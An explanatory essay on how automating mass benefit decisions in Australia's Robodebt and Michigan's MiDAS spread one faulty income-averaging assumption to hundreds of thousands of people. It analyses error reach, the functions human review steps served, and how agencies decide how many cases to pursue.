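# Removing human steps from mass government decisions: how one error reaches hundreds of thousands of people, and how to limit it

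## How Robodebt and MiDAS turned one assumption into mass decisions

Benefit agencies decide who qualifies for money, how much each person should get and who must pay some of it back. A large agency makes hundreds of thousands of these decisions. For a long time, the process included human steps, which are points where a person must act before a case can continue. A member of staff had to open the file, write to an employer or sign the notice. Staff are slow and expensive, so agencies have good reasons to remove human steps, and much routine administration now runs without them.

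Robodebt and MiDAS are the standard examples of how removing human steps from government decisions can go wrong. Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme that demanded money back from current and former benefit recipients between 2015 and 2019. MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, is the software the US state of Michigan used to accuse unemployed people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. Both treated an unexplained mismatch between two sets of records as proof against the person.

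### Robodebt: one case before and after

The Australian benefits involved depended on what a person earned each fortnight. The tax office normally held only an annual total reported by employers. A gap between the two sets of figures might mean someone had hidden earnings, or nothing.

*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by Australia's acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes how the Department of Human Services used to deal with such a gap. A compliance officer sent the person a legal notice asking for payslips. If the person sent none, or the payslips did not settle the matter, the officer used statutory powers to get payroll records from the employer, which showed pay for each fortnight. The officer entered those figures into a debt calculator and only then decided whether the person owed anything. Department guidelines allowed officers to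 spread an annual figure over the period, but only "if every possible means of obtaining the actual income information has been ...".

In July 2015, a year before the software arrived, officers stopped asking employers for records. They wrote to the person instead, and if the person didn't reply, they spread the tax office's income figure over the period by hand. Services Australia, as the agency is now called, counts this manual phase as part of the scheme, along with a pilot in early 2015 and several later versions under different official names.

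In July 2016 the department launched the Online Compliance Intervention, which automated most of the officer's work. As Glenn describes the process, the software first sent a letter to the person's online government account or last known address. The letter pointed out the discrepancy and gave the person 21 days to "confirm" the income information online. Until January 2017 it included no telephone number. If the person still did nothing after a reminder, the software divided the reported income evenly over the period of employment, calculated a debt and issued a notice, and ordinary debt recovery began. The software also added a ten per cent recovery fee, which under the old process an officer could apply only after considering whether the person had a reasonable excuse.

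Even people who went online could have their earnings averaged. One man, whom Glenn calls Mr S, had worked irregular shifts as a security guard. The annual total on the screen was correct, so he accepted it, and the software spread it across his whole period of employment. He received a demand for A$3,777.43, which fell to zero after he asked for a reassessment and supplied more detail. If someone entered earnings for only some fortnights, the software averaged the remainder over the others. Staff saw some cases, mainly those where the answers fell outside preset tolerances. In early 2017 the department lengthened the deadline and sent more of the complicated files to officers, but averaging remained the fallback.

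Income averaging means dividing a person's annual income evenly across fortnights and treating the result as what they earned in each. Auto-adjudication means software issuing a decision about a person without anyone examining the case. Robodebt's manual phase of 2015–16 used income averaging without auto-adjudication, so the faulty assumption was already in use before software spread it.

### Why averaging creates false debts

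For example, someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, at A$2,000 a fortnight, then lose the job and claim benefit for the other half. They truthfully report no income for those 13 fortnights. The tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, and averaging spreads this evenly across all 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. The person therefore appears to have concealed A$13,000 of income while on benefit.

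To see how that becomes a debt, suppose a benefit of A$500 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. (The real income tests were more complicated.) At an income of A$1,000 the correct payment would be A$50, so the agency appears to have overpaid A$450 each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights that adds up to A$5,850, and the ten per cent fee brings the demand to A$6,435, although the true debt is nil. In general, if the employer reports total pay *Y* over *n* fortnights, averaging sets income at *Y*/*n* in each. The alleged debt is the total the agency paid over the fortnights on benefit, minus the total it would have owed at that income.

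The software averaged income over the period of employment that the employer had reported, which was not always the full year, so the debt in this example depends on the employer having reported the wrong dates. If the employer had correctly reported six months, the software would have assigned A$2,000 to each working fortnight and nothing to the rest, and no debt would have appeared. But employers' dates were often imprecise. Glenn describes a Ms H, who stopped working for a business in November 2010 but whose tax record showed her employed there for the whole financial year. She was asked to repay A$5,874.53, and that debt too was reduced to zero. He also gives the example of a student who works two weeks in each holiday, and whose employer may report this as one unbroken job.

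Even with correct dates, averaging can give wrong results for people whose pay goes up and down. Under the same invented benefit, someone who earns nothing one fortnight and A$2,000 the next should receive A$500 over the two. Averaging treats their income as A$1,000 in each fortnight, which reduces their total entitlement to A$100 and creates a false debt of A$400. Smaller swings can have the opposite effect. A person alternating between nothing and A$200 is due A$950, but averaging puts the entitlement at A$1,000 and hides a real overpayment of A$50. Glenn also found that averaging had favoured some people and overstated the debts of others.

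The assumption fails more often when fewer recipients have steady pay. Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar who analysed the scheme for the royal commission into it, wrote on Austaxpolicy that averaging in effect assumed stable earnings through a whole year. That is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, especially students, whose academic year spans two tax years. According to ANU Reporter's *income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he had warned of the mistake in 2017 and had thought then that the department could not possibly have made it. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the Federal Court judgment that approved the first settlement with recipients, Murphy (2021) held that the weakness should have been obvious to the senior officials and ministers in charge.

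### MiDAS: from a mismatch to a fraud finding

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency was under financial strain when it built MiDAS. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* reports that the agency owed the federal government US$3.8 billion in 2010. It also reports that the state's auditor general had found the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had collected no fraud penalties for more than three years. The new system cost about US$44 million and replaced a 30-year-old mainframe. Charette's *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System* lists its aims: to pay only those entitled, to handle claims faster, and to cut more than 400 jobs, about a third of the staff.

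Charette writes that the agency refused to explain exactly why MiDAS failed, and much of what outsiders know about its rules comes from claimants' lawsuits. A case usually began when a worker and an employer had told the agency different things, for instance about wages or why a job had ended. The software sent the worker a questionnaire. If the worker did not answer in time, or gave an answer that the rules counted as an admission, MiDAS could issue a fraud finding without anyone looking at the file. Charette writes that the notices almost ensured that some people would admit to fraud by accident.

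Earnings data alone could produce the conflict, through a method much like Australia's. Michigan employers reported wages by the quarter, and the system could spread those wages evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. A worker who earned US$6,500 in the first five weeks and was then laid off would appear to have earned US$500 every week. If the worker truthfully reported earning nothing in week nine, that would look like a lie.

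The legal consequences were much heavier in Michigan than in Australia. A Robodebt notice claimed that someone had been overpaid, which can happen innocently. MiDAS alleged fraud, which involves intent, and a gap between two records is poor evidence of intent. Michigan added a penalty of four times the alleged overpayment, so US$1,000 became a demand for US$5,000. The state could then take wages and tax refunds, and refer people who did not pay for prosecution. In a little over a year, the agency's holdings rose from around US$3 million to more than US$69 million.

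MiDAS had other faults. Charette reports that it accused some people who had never received unemployment benefit, and that some findings apparently rested on missing or corrupt data. It is therefore a less clear example of a single error than Robodebt, where one rule accounts for nearly all of the unlawful debts.

### Fixed rules and shared errors

Both schemes used software to apply fixed rules that people had written in advance. In a learned model, which is what most people now mean by AI, a program derives the rule from examples and nobody writes it out. Carr cites a headline that blames the Michigan accusations on "faulty AI", but producing them did not require a learned model.

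The Australian software did not malfunction either. Glenn examined its business rules and thought they were clear. He was also satisfied that the debts were accurate given the information the department had. More than two years later, the government conceded in court that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The arithmetic was right, but the department did not know what people had earned in each fortnight.

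An officer who misreads a payslip gets one case wrong, and the next officer probably will not repeat the mistake. But a wrong rule causes the same error in every decision it applies to, which is known as common-cause error. The number of decisions affected depends on the agency's processing capacity, or how many cases it can handle in a given time, and on its marginal cost, or what it spends to pursue one more case. In Australia, capacity had been roughly 20,000 investigations a year. Automation raised that capacity enormously and cut the marginal cost to almost nothing.

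### What the published totals count

Totals for Robodebt run from about 126,000 to more than a million because they count people, debts or reviews over different periods. The court figures are the most reliable. Murphy found that the Commonwealth had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion on the basis of averaging and had recovered about A$751 million of it from some 381,000 people. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, repeated those sums when he approved a second, larger settlement. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Supplementary Submission Inquiry into Centrelinks compliance program* gives the number of averaged debts that the government promised in May 2020 to refund or cancel. SBS's *$24m of $300m Centrelink debts collected* reports what officials told the Senate about the first months of the online system, and IT Security Guru's *615,000+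 robo-debts raised since data-matching project’s inception* (2020) reports what they said about its first three years.

| Scheme | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | about 433,000 | people with debts based on averaging, July 2015 to November 2019 | Murphy; Beach |
| Robodebt | about 648,000 | members of the class action, including people whose debts rested on their own payslips or bank statements | Murphy |
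| Robodebt | 470,000 | debts based wholly or partly on averaging | Commonwealth Ombudsman |
| Robodebt | 1,159,662 | reviews begun, July 2016 to August 2019 | IT Security Guru |
| Robodebt | 617,018 | debts raised in the same period; one review could produce several | IT Security Guru |
| Robodebt | more than 133,000 | debts raised in the second half of 2016 | SBS |
| Robodebt | 126,571 | people sent debt notices under the online system in 2016 | Glenn |
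| MiDAS | 40,195 | fraud cases decided by software alone, October 2013 to September 2015 | Charette |
| MiDAS | 22,589 | fraud cases in which staff had some part, same period | Charette |
| MiDAS | more than 34,000 | people wrongly accused | Charette |
| MiDAS | about 40,000 | people wrongly accused | Carr |

The two counts of people wrongly accused in Michigan differ. Charette's count matches the share of software-only cases that a later review judged wrong, so it appears to leave out mistakes in cases that staff handled. Carr's count is close to the total number of software-only cases, including those that were correct.

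### Terms for reach, time and repair

A fault's blast radius is the number of people it can reach before someone contains it. For the averaging rule, that was about 433,000. An agency can limit the blast radius with a staged rollout, releasing a system to successively larger groups and setting a test to pass before each expansion. The Australian department started with about 1,000 cases in July 2016 but moved to the full release in September, and Glenn thought it should have expanded more slowly. He also suggested testing a sizeable sample of the debts already raised. A sampled audit fully re-examines randomly chosen cases to estimate the error rate. A circuit breaker is a preset threshold that automatically halts a system when crossed. One for Robodebt might have stopped new notices once a given share of reassessed debts had fallen to zero.

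Blast radius grows with time. Detection lag is the time from the first wrong decision until someone able to act recognises the fault. Time to stop is the time from the first wrong decision to the last, so it also includes any delay after recognition. MiDAS issued fraud findings without staff for about two years, and Robodebt's time to stop was more than four years. Beach considered that the scheme's unlawfulness had certainly become clear by 2017. On that view, the detection lag was at most two years, and the demands continued for about two and a half years afterwards. He left open the possibility that officials already understood the problem in March 2015, in which case there was no detection lag.

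The last two terms concern people who object to a decision. The reversal rate is the share of appealed decisions that are overturned. In Michigan, a surge of appeals in which the accusations repeatedly failed led lawyers to the automated findings. Correction capacity is the number of disputed decisions that an agency can properly re-examine in a given time. Re-examination still needed people. The software calculated that Ms D, whose case Glenn describes, owed A$2,203.24, but the debt fell to A$332.21 after a specialist went through her payslips.

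## Finding out what the human step was doing

Before an agency removes a human step, it usually describes the step by its result. It might have described an Australian compliance officer's step as "works out the debt", which software can do. But officers also chose which files to open and wrote to employers, and they could finish only a limited number of cases a year. An agency that automates only the calculation may lose the officers' other work and the limit on cases without noticing.

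A human step can have at least five functions. It limits how many cases the agency pursues. It also filters them, because staff who cannot pursue every case tend to choose the strongest. It brings in evidence from outside the file. It lets someone use discretion, meaning a choice the law leaves open, such as whether to waive a penalty. People who handle many cases may also notice that a rule is wrong. One officer often did all of this in a single case, so a procedure manual may not list the functions separately.

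The agency can build a useful inventory of what staff do by tracing their work through a sample of finished cases. Manuals are a poor substitute, because they leave out habits, shortcuts and telephone calls. The agency should also look at the cases that staff never reached. For each function in the inventory, someone then writes down what will perform it after the change. If nothing will, a named person should accept that in writing. The agency has to take baseline measurements while staff still do the work, because otherwise it will have nothing to compare the new process with.

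| Function | What to measure before the change | How it can disappear unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting volume | cases flagged and cases finished each month | managers start to treat unexamined cases as a backlog |
| Choosing the strongest cases | how often cases prove right at each level of the ranking | the ranking survives, but every case goes through |
| Gathering evidence | how often evidence from outside the file changes the result | the person affected now has to supply it |
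| Using discretion | how often staff waive or reduce something, and why | a default answer replaces the choice |
| Noticing a wrong rule | what staff reported, and what changed afterwards | nobody compares the rule's results with the facts any more |

### A limit that nobody had planned

Matching tax records against benefit records gave the Australian department roughly 300,000 possible discrepancies a year. According to Glenn, it ranked them by risk and investigated roughly 20,000 of the highest-risk ones, about one in fifteen, because it lacked the resources to do more by hand. For 2016–17 it planned approximately 783,000 interventions, more than two years' worth of discrepancies. It had stored its matches since 2010–11 and meant to go back through them. *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, a 2017 paper from the Ombudsman's office by Meers, Durvasula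 and colleagues, reports that the software generated about 20,000 letters a week, which was about the number of cases officers had investigated in a year.

The staffing budget set the figure of 20,000 cases a year. Nobody had chosen it to limit harm, but it did. Even if every decision had been wrong, officers working at that rate would have made fewer than 90,000 of them between July 2015 and November 2019. Averaging reached about 433,000 people in that time.

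*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015), by Woodrow Hartzog, Gregory Conti and colleagues, makes a general case for this kind of limit. It argues that lawmakers write many laws expecting enforcement to be patchy and sometimes lenient, and that inefficiency protects people from perfect enforcement of those laws. A speed limit that police enforce now and then becomes much harsher if a device reports every breach. The paper argues that designers of automated enforcement should deliberately keep some inefficiency. Its argument mainly concerns laws that work as written but become too severe when applied to everyone. The case for a limit is stronger for Robodebt, which calculated debts wrongly, because there is no public interest in collecting a debt that does not exist.

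Officials in the department saw the limit as a defect. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation into six people the royal commission had referred, reproduces emails and drafts from 2014. That April, a director asked colleagues why staff needed to "seek additional verification" of data from a trusted third party. In October another manager wrote about "the large number of matches we create with no capacity to complete". Ten days later a colleague told him that nobody had started work on 866,857 matches from three financial years. By December a draft proposal called them "a pool of residual work" and set out an intervention for each one. A draft ministerial brief in January 2015 estimated the savings and debts at A$1.2 billion.

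A match was a lead, and the department had ranked most of these leads below its cut-off. Describing them as residual work made more processing capacity the obvious remedy and made the question of whether they were good enough to pursue secondary.

In a November 2014 email, a manager wrote that the department had matches for 260,000 people for 2013–14 and resources to review about 30,000 of them, somewhat more than Glenn's figure. Under the email's plan, the highest-risk reviews would stay as they were, and the new method would cover people outside the high-risk group. Keeping experienced staff on the cases most likely to produce debts made some sense, but it meant that the department would investigate people least when it had the weakest indications against them.

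### How the other functions went missing

The department kept ranking cases, based partly on how long a person had received benefits and how far the yearly totals differed. Officers had taken the 20,000 highest-ranked cases each year. The manual phase took the next 100,000, and from July 2016 the software received all the remaining files. Once the department intended to pursue every case, the ranking determined only the order.

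Glenn criticised the project team for overlooking this, since the later files may well have included more discrepancies that were not debts. The department's 2015 pilot gives some support to this concern, because 76.8 per cent of interventions in its targeted risk categories produced a debt, against 69.6 per cent overall. These figures are only weak evidence about accuracy, because they count debts that the department raised, whether or not people owed them.

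A high rank did not prove much by itself either. The worker who earned A$26,000 in half a year and truthfully claimed benefit for the other half would score high on both the gap between the totals and the time on benefit. Such a crude ranking was good enough for the old process because an officer then found out what the person had earned.

Some of that checking was simple. In one of Glenn's examples, a person had told the benefit agency they worked for "Maccas", while the tax office had the employer's proper name. An officer could resolve that by searching the business register or having a conversation. Between 2007 and 2010, the department dropped about 17 to 25 per cent of discrepancies after contacting the person. Under the online system it dropped about 20 per cent, which Glenn took as a sign of consistency. But the software was working through weaker cases, so the share dropped should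 have risen. That it stayed steady may mean that averaging was turning poor leads into debts.

Meers and colleagues call the decision to stop obtaining payroll data "fundamental to the efficiency and scale of the system". The manual phase of 2015–16 supports them. Officers still handled every case and spoke to everyone who replied, but they no longer obtained payroll data from employers, and they got through 100,000 discrepancies, about five times the old annual number. Extra staff may explain part of the increase. Even so, much of the old limit on the number of cases seems to have come from gathering this evidence, a step that ended before the software was introduced.

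Michigan lost evidence in a more accidental way. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* (2017), a reprinted newspaper investigation, describes a man who faxed a form to the unemployment agency. The fax went into a document store that the agency's MiDAS software could not read, and the agency accused him of fraud. A judge reversed the finding in January 2015. An employee could have checked the document store. Probably no one at the agency had decided that faxed evidence should not count.

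In Australia, discretion stayed in the law after the human step was removed. The ten per cent recovery fee still did not apply to anyone with a reasonable excuse. The original software displayed a question about whether any "personal factors" had affected the person's ability to declare their income correctly. It added the fee if they answered no or had not answered by the time it raised the debt. Glenn lists people whom an officer with access to the record might have excused. One had declared the income, but staff had failed to enter it. Another believed they had declared everything accurately and, because the question came before any mention of a debt, had no reason to think they needed an excuse.

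Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis anticipated this in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), a study that drew on Dutch agencies handling student grants and traffic fines. In a system-level bureaucracy, software decides the ordinary cases, and staff mostly build and maintain it or deal with the public. Discretion passes to the people who translate the law into rules for the software. They exercise it once for everyone, without seeing any of the people affected, as whoever worded the "personal factors" question did. Bovens and Zouridis also saw advantages in the change, because software can treat like cases alike and its decisions don't depend on whether an official dislikes someone.

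Whether officers could notice a wrong rule depended largely on the evidence they collected. An officer who obtained payroll records could see how far a person's real fortnightly pay differed from the average, and with thousands of such cases a year, officers could have found the pattern. The department's guidelines already warned that averaging could go wrong for people who had worked only part of the year. Once officers stopped asking employers for payroll records, they no longer made the comparison.

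Some people in government knew of problems with averaging. A planning note from December 2014, cited by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, recorded that debts rose by 13.06 per cent when staff applied income smoothing, another name for averaging. By then, policy officials in a second department had concluded that the calculation did not follow the law. Yet when Glenn asked in 2017 whether anyone had modelled how many debts averaging would overstate and how many it would understate, the department told him that nobody had. An assistant director in the compliance branch later recalled that discussions with the department's lawyers had led to the view that inaccurate debts were an existing risk, which internal reviews and appeals dealt with. In practice, this meant that the people who received the demands had to notice the errors themselves.

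### Did staff make Michigan's findings more accurate?

Figures from Michigan appear to measure directly how much difference a human step makes. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of the state Unemployment Insurance Agency's review of 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Software alone had decided 40,195 of them, and reviewers reversed 85 per cent of these, or about 34,200. In the other 22,589, the software had started the case and then referred it to an investigator. Reviewers reversed 44 per cent of those, or about 9,900.

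Some people still owed money after a reversal. The agency maintained that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. The percentages measure unfounded accusations of fraud, and the share of people who had been paid correctly was lower.

The gap between 85 and 44 per cent could mean that investigators caught many false accusations, or that they received a different kind of case. In *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the agency described the second group as cases that involved both staff and contact with the claimant. The software could find fraud by default when a claimant did not answer, whereas an answer gave staff or software some information to judge by. Error rates also varied within the fully automated group. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) gives 93 per cent for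 the first cases that the state re-examined, well above the group's final figure.

To test the first explanation, suppose investigators had received the same mix of cases as the software decided alone, in which only 15 in every 100 accusations were sound. About 12,650 of their findings survived the later review. To find that many sound cases, they would have needed around 84,000 referrals. They would have had to clear nearly 62,000 people, rejecting 86 per cent of the false accusations and none of the sound ones. If they had also cleared some sound cases by mistake, they would have needed even more referrals.

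This can't be ruled out, because the agency didn't say how many cases it had cleared when it announced its results. But 84,000 referrals to investigators alone would exceed the total of about 67,700 fraud findings that were in the review or settled on appeal. So a different mix of cases probably explains much of the gap. The agency could have found out by randomly assigning flagged cases to software or investigators and then re-examining both groups.

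The reasons for the staff errors are more informative than the overall reversal rate. By May 2017 reviewers had re-examined 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that in 72 per cent of the reversals, the agency had originally averaged wages over a whole quarter. That is about 4,950 cases, or one in three of those re-examined. Excluding them, the reversal rate would have been about 20 per cent.

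So staff had handled thousands of cases in which the faulty rule was used. Some of the reversed accusations may have been true, because reviewers overturned findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often would not. In another 15 per cent of the reversals, reviewers had reached the claimant and obtained new information. The original staff had perhaps been free to disagree with the software, but they had not always gathered the information that would have given them a reason to.

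### When staff apply the wrong rule themselves

Australian staff made a related mistake for years before Robodebt. In *Lessons in lawfulness*, Anderson (2023), a later Commonwealth Ombudsman, found that decision-makers had unlawfully used income apportionment from at least 2003 until December 2020. They spread the pay on a payslip evenly over the days it covered, even when those days fell in two different benefit fortnights. The payslips covered periods of a week to a month, whereas Robodebt started from annual totals. The law at the time allowed apportionment for people with regular hours and pay, but staff also applied it to people whose earnings varied.

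In Anderson's example, a casual worker has a payslip for A$1,400 that covers the second week of one benefit fortnight and the first week of the next. The worker earned A$1,120 of it in the first fortnight and A$280 in the second, but apportionment assigns A$700 to each. Under the invented benefit from the averaging examples (A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar above A$100), the worker should receive A$410 over the four weeks, and apportionment gives A$400. This A$10 underpayment is easy to miss, and with other patterns of work the error favours the recipient.

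When Services Australia recalculated a sample of apportioned debts, 264 in the main group went down and 119 went up, out of about 410. Katy Gallagher, the finance minister, has stressed that many of the changes were small. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Resolution Approach to Income Apportionment* (2025) puts the outstanding debts that may be affected at around 148,000 and estimates that people had already repaid about 97 per cent of the total. Together those figures imply about five million debts, with an average age of 19 years.

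This case is the best evidence against treating human steps as a safeguard in themselves. The ceiling of 20,000 investigations a year did not limit the error, because apportionment was part of the everyday calculation for people with earnings. Staff did not correct one another because they shared one reading of the law, which produced a common-cause error like those in software. Anderson was satisfied that the agencies had genuinely misunderstood the legislation, and people who sincerely believe a wrong rule are unlikely to report it. He contrasted this misunderstanding with Robodebt, where the agencies had known that the law needed to change.

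Robodebt's averaging rule has a similar history. The department told Glenn that, since the early 1980s, staff had averaged tax data when they lacked detailed information. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that this had apparently produced few overestimates and hardly any complaints, because experienced officers had first asked employers and recipients for the facts. In 2015 officers were still making the decisions but had stopped asking employers, and false debts followed. The investigation before averaging had protected people, rather than the presence of an officer at the end of the process.

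Undoing an old manual error is also slow, because only a person going through each file can tell which apportioned debts are wrong. The Office of Impact Analysis warned that reopening these debts would occupy thousands of officials for many years. The government instead made the old calculations lawful retrospectively, and the Parliamentary Library found no clear justification for this in the explanatory papers. People with affected debts can apply for a payment of up to A$600, according to the Parliamentary Library's *Miscalculation*. CSMC (2026), an organisation for single mothers, warns applicants that the payment does not cancel the debt.

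### What slow processes cost

A shortage of staff protects some people by accident and harms others. The political scientist Michael Lipsky explained why in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). He studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public and never have enough time for everyone. They cope by making people wait, following routines and favouring cases that look likely to succeed. Lipsky argued that, for the public, these habits in effect become the policy, regardless of the legislation. They also leave room for prejudice, since an official who must choose whom to help may choose people who seem deserving.

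The Australian process had both problems. The department left about 280,000 discrepancies a year unexamined, so of two people with equally real overpayments, one might have to repay while the other heard nothing. It was also often late in contacting the people it did pursue. The draft brief of January 2015 said that reviews frequently took place up to three years after a person had stopped complying, when the debts were already substantial. The brief was arguing for a replacement, but its point about delay is sound. An overpayment of A$50 a fortnight grows to A$1,300 in a year and A$3,900 in three, and a prompt letter would have prevented most of that debt.

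Delay does more harm when the agency owes the money. Someone waiting for a first unemployment payment gains nothing from a human step that takes six weeks, unless it prevents a wrong refusal. Removing the step may be the right choice in such cases, if the agency knows which of the five functions the step performed. The ceiling on volume is among the easiest functions to replace, because an agency can set a maximum number of cases, but it has to decide what the maximum should be.

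## Deciding how many cases to pursue when each costs almost nothing

Once staff time no longer limits how many cases an agency takes on, somebody has to choose the number. An agency that counts only its own costs will pursue a case whenever it expects to collect more than it spends. If *p* is the chance that a debt is real, *R* the sum the agency would recover and *c* what the case costs it, the agency pursues the case when *p* × *R* is greater than *c*, that is, when *p* is greater than *c*/*R*.

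Suppose a typical debt is A$1,500. If a case costs A$300 to pursue, it is worth pursuing only when the chance of a real debt is above 20 per cent. If software cuts the cost to A$3, the threshold falls to 0.2 per cent, or one chance in 500. An agency following the same rule as before would then write to people who almost certainly owe nothing.

This calculation leaves out *h*, the harm to each person wrongly pursued. With it included, the expected gain from a case is *pR* − *c* − (1 − *p*)*h*, which is positive when *p* is greater than (*c* + *h*)/(*R* + *h*). If *h* is A$200, the threshold is about 29 per cent when a case costs A$300 and about 12 per cent when it costs A$3. If processing were free, the threshold would still be just below 12 per cent. When *c* is tiny, how many cases to pursue depends almost entirely on *h*, which the agency does not bear.

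Suppose an agency ranks 100,000 leads by the chance of a real debt, which falls evenly from 80 per cent at the top to zero at the bottom. If it pursues only leads with at least a 20 per cent chance, it pursues the first 75,000. If it lowers that threshold to 0.2 per cent, it pursues all but 250. The extra 24,750 cases contain about 2,500 real debts and 22,250 people who owe nothing. The agency gains about A$3.7 million from these cases, while the people wrongly pursued lose about A$4.5 million. Yet the share of all pursued cases that prove right falls only from 50 to 40 per cent. That average hides the fact that nine in ten of the added cases are wrong, so the agency needs to check the lowest-ranked batch separately.

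The inputs *p* and *h* are hard to estimate, because an agency can learn *p* only by properly re-examining a sample of cases, and *h* varies enormously from person to person. Counting all of *R* as a gain also favours the agency, because recovery moves money from one person to everyone else. If the public benefit is worth half the sum recovered, the threshold at A$3 a case rises from 12 to 21 per cent.

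The agency's own version has a worse flaw, because it assumes that false debts bring in nothing. Some people pay demands they do not owe, and Robodebt's unlawful demands brought in money on a large scale. If one in 100 wrongly pursued people pays A$1,500, the average false case brings in A$15, five times what it costs. An agency that looked only at its accounts would then have no reason to stop before the end of the list.

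### Moving the cost of evidence to the citizen

An agency's cost per case can fall because software does the work more cheaply or because someone else now does it. Much of Robodebt's saving came from shifting work to recipients. The National Anti-Corruption Commission describes how recipients had to rebut the averaged figure. They lacked the officers' legal power to obtain payroll records, and sometimes the jobs in question were ones they had left five or six years earlier.

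The department counted its officers' time as a saving but did not count the time recipients spent. The total work may even have grown, because a former employee can find it much harder than a government officer to get an answer from an old employer. People who do owe money also have to search for evidence, and *h* does not include that burden. If responding costs each person A$100, and those wrongly pursued suffer a further A$200 of harm, the threshold at A$3 a case is about 18 per cent.

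A$200 may be far too low a figure for the harm. Kruth's *New unemployment system flags more fraud, but advocates say many are innocent* describes George Patterson, a Michigan millwright who kept a ledger of his jobs and benefit claims. The state accused him of fraud and demanded US$18,000. He hired a lawyer with US$2,000 he had set aside for taxes, and a judge found no evidence of fraud. The agency later issued another finding against him for the same period. With a harm of 2,000 and the other figures unchanged, the threshold would be 57 per cent. David Vela, an electrician, first learned of the fraud accusation against him when a quarter of his weekly pay began to disappear, because the agency had sent the notice to the wrong address two years earlier.

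### What happened to Michigan's caseload and penalty fund

Michigan's unemployment agency established more than 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, its first full year with MiDAS. Kruth reports that this was over five times the yearly average. The size of the agency's later review makes that number plausible. But so many cases were reversed that better detection probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

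Penalties made weak cases more profitable. Michigan added a penalty of four times the alleged overpayment, so an alleged overpayment of US$1,500 became a demand for US$7,500. At US$3 a case, an agency counting only its own costs would break even if only one accusation in 2,500 was sound. In *Automated Stategraft*, Kohl, a law professor who has represented claimants, identifies the holdings that grew to more than US$69 million under MiDAS as the state's penalty and interest fund. Kohl adds that the state later cut the penalty to 100 per cent of the overpayment.

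False findings could add to the fund as easily as true ones, so its growth does not measure fraud. Nor does it prove that officials wanted false accusations. But the agency's finances showed no sign of the fault and looked healthier as it spread. Many people also could not object in time. According to Kohl, the agency reopened claims going back to 2007, sent notices to old addresses, and treated a finding as final after 30 days even if the claimant had never received notice of it.

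### Robodebt's savings and its final cost

As later budgets expanded the Australian scheme, the projected savings grew from A$1.2 billion in the draft brief of January 2015 to almost A$4.8 billion. Catherine Holmes's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) put the actual savings at about A$406 million. Building, running, suspending and unwinding the scheme had cost about A$971 million, so the government had lost about A$565 million, even before the second settlement with recipients.

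The A$971 million comes to roughly A$840 for each of the 1.16 million reviews begun between July 2016 and August 2019. This average is crude because the spending also covered other years, but it shows why *c* should include the expected cost of correcting mistakes. Sending one more letter cost almost nothing, but the department later had to pay people to trace, recalculate and refund the resulting debts.

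### Britain's mass review of benefit claims

The United Kingdom is now checking claims for Universal Credit, its main working-age benefit, on a similar scale, but with people doing the checking. Under the Targeted Case Review programme, the Department for Work and Pensions selects existing claims that seem likely to be wrong, and some at random. An agent asks the claimant for evidence and interviews them by telephone, and department staff make any decision about entitlement. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending, reports in *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) that the programme grew from seven agents in February 2022 to about 6,000 in 2024–25. Each completed about one review a day.

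The Department for Work and Pensions' *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) gives the official results up to March 2025. The table also includes the error rates the department had expected, taken from the audit report.

| Year | Reviews completed | Claims with an error | Error rate expected | Savings, by when staff found the error | Savings, by when they take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
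| 2022–23 | 24,180 | 32% | 34% | £37m | £14m |
| 2023–24 | 202,130 | 24% | 25% | £230m | £89m |
| 2024–25 | 923,630 | 20% | 24% | £901m | £478m |
| Total | 1,149,940 | 21% | | £1,168m | £581m |

The two savings totals cover the same work. When staff correct a claim, the department estimates how long the overpayment would have continued and counts the future payments it has avoided. The larger total includes all of these payments at once, while the smaller one includes each when it would have fallen due. In 2026 a department spokesperson put the savings at £1.7 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, but without a breakdown that figure is hard to compare with either total. The department's target is £13.6 billion by March 2030, and PublicTechnology's *DWP to extend benefit error review regime* (2025) reports that the government has since extended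 the programme by a year to 2031.

IBTimes UK reports that the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, found that only 21 per cent of reviews identify an error. The official statistics confirm this, with staff finding an error in 243,600 claims and none in about 906,000 reviews. The errors include underpayments and honest mistakes, so 21 per cent is not a fraud rate.

It is less clear whether the targeting works. In 2024–25, the department found errors in 24 per cent of the randomly sampled Universal Credit claims it checks for its annual statistics, compared with 20 per cent in the reviews. The department told the National Audit Office that the two are hard to compare, because the random sample counts any error of 10p or more while the reviews look for larger ones. It also says targeting raises the rate at which reviews find errors by about 12 percentage points. That could be true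 despite the random sample's higher error rate if many of the errors in the sample are tiny. The department could settle the matter by publishing the share of errors above the same value in both groups.

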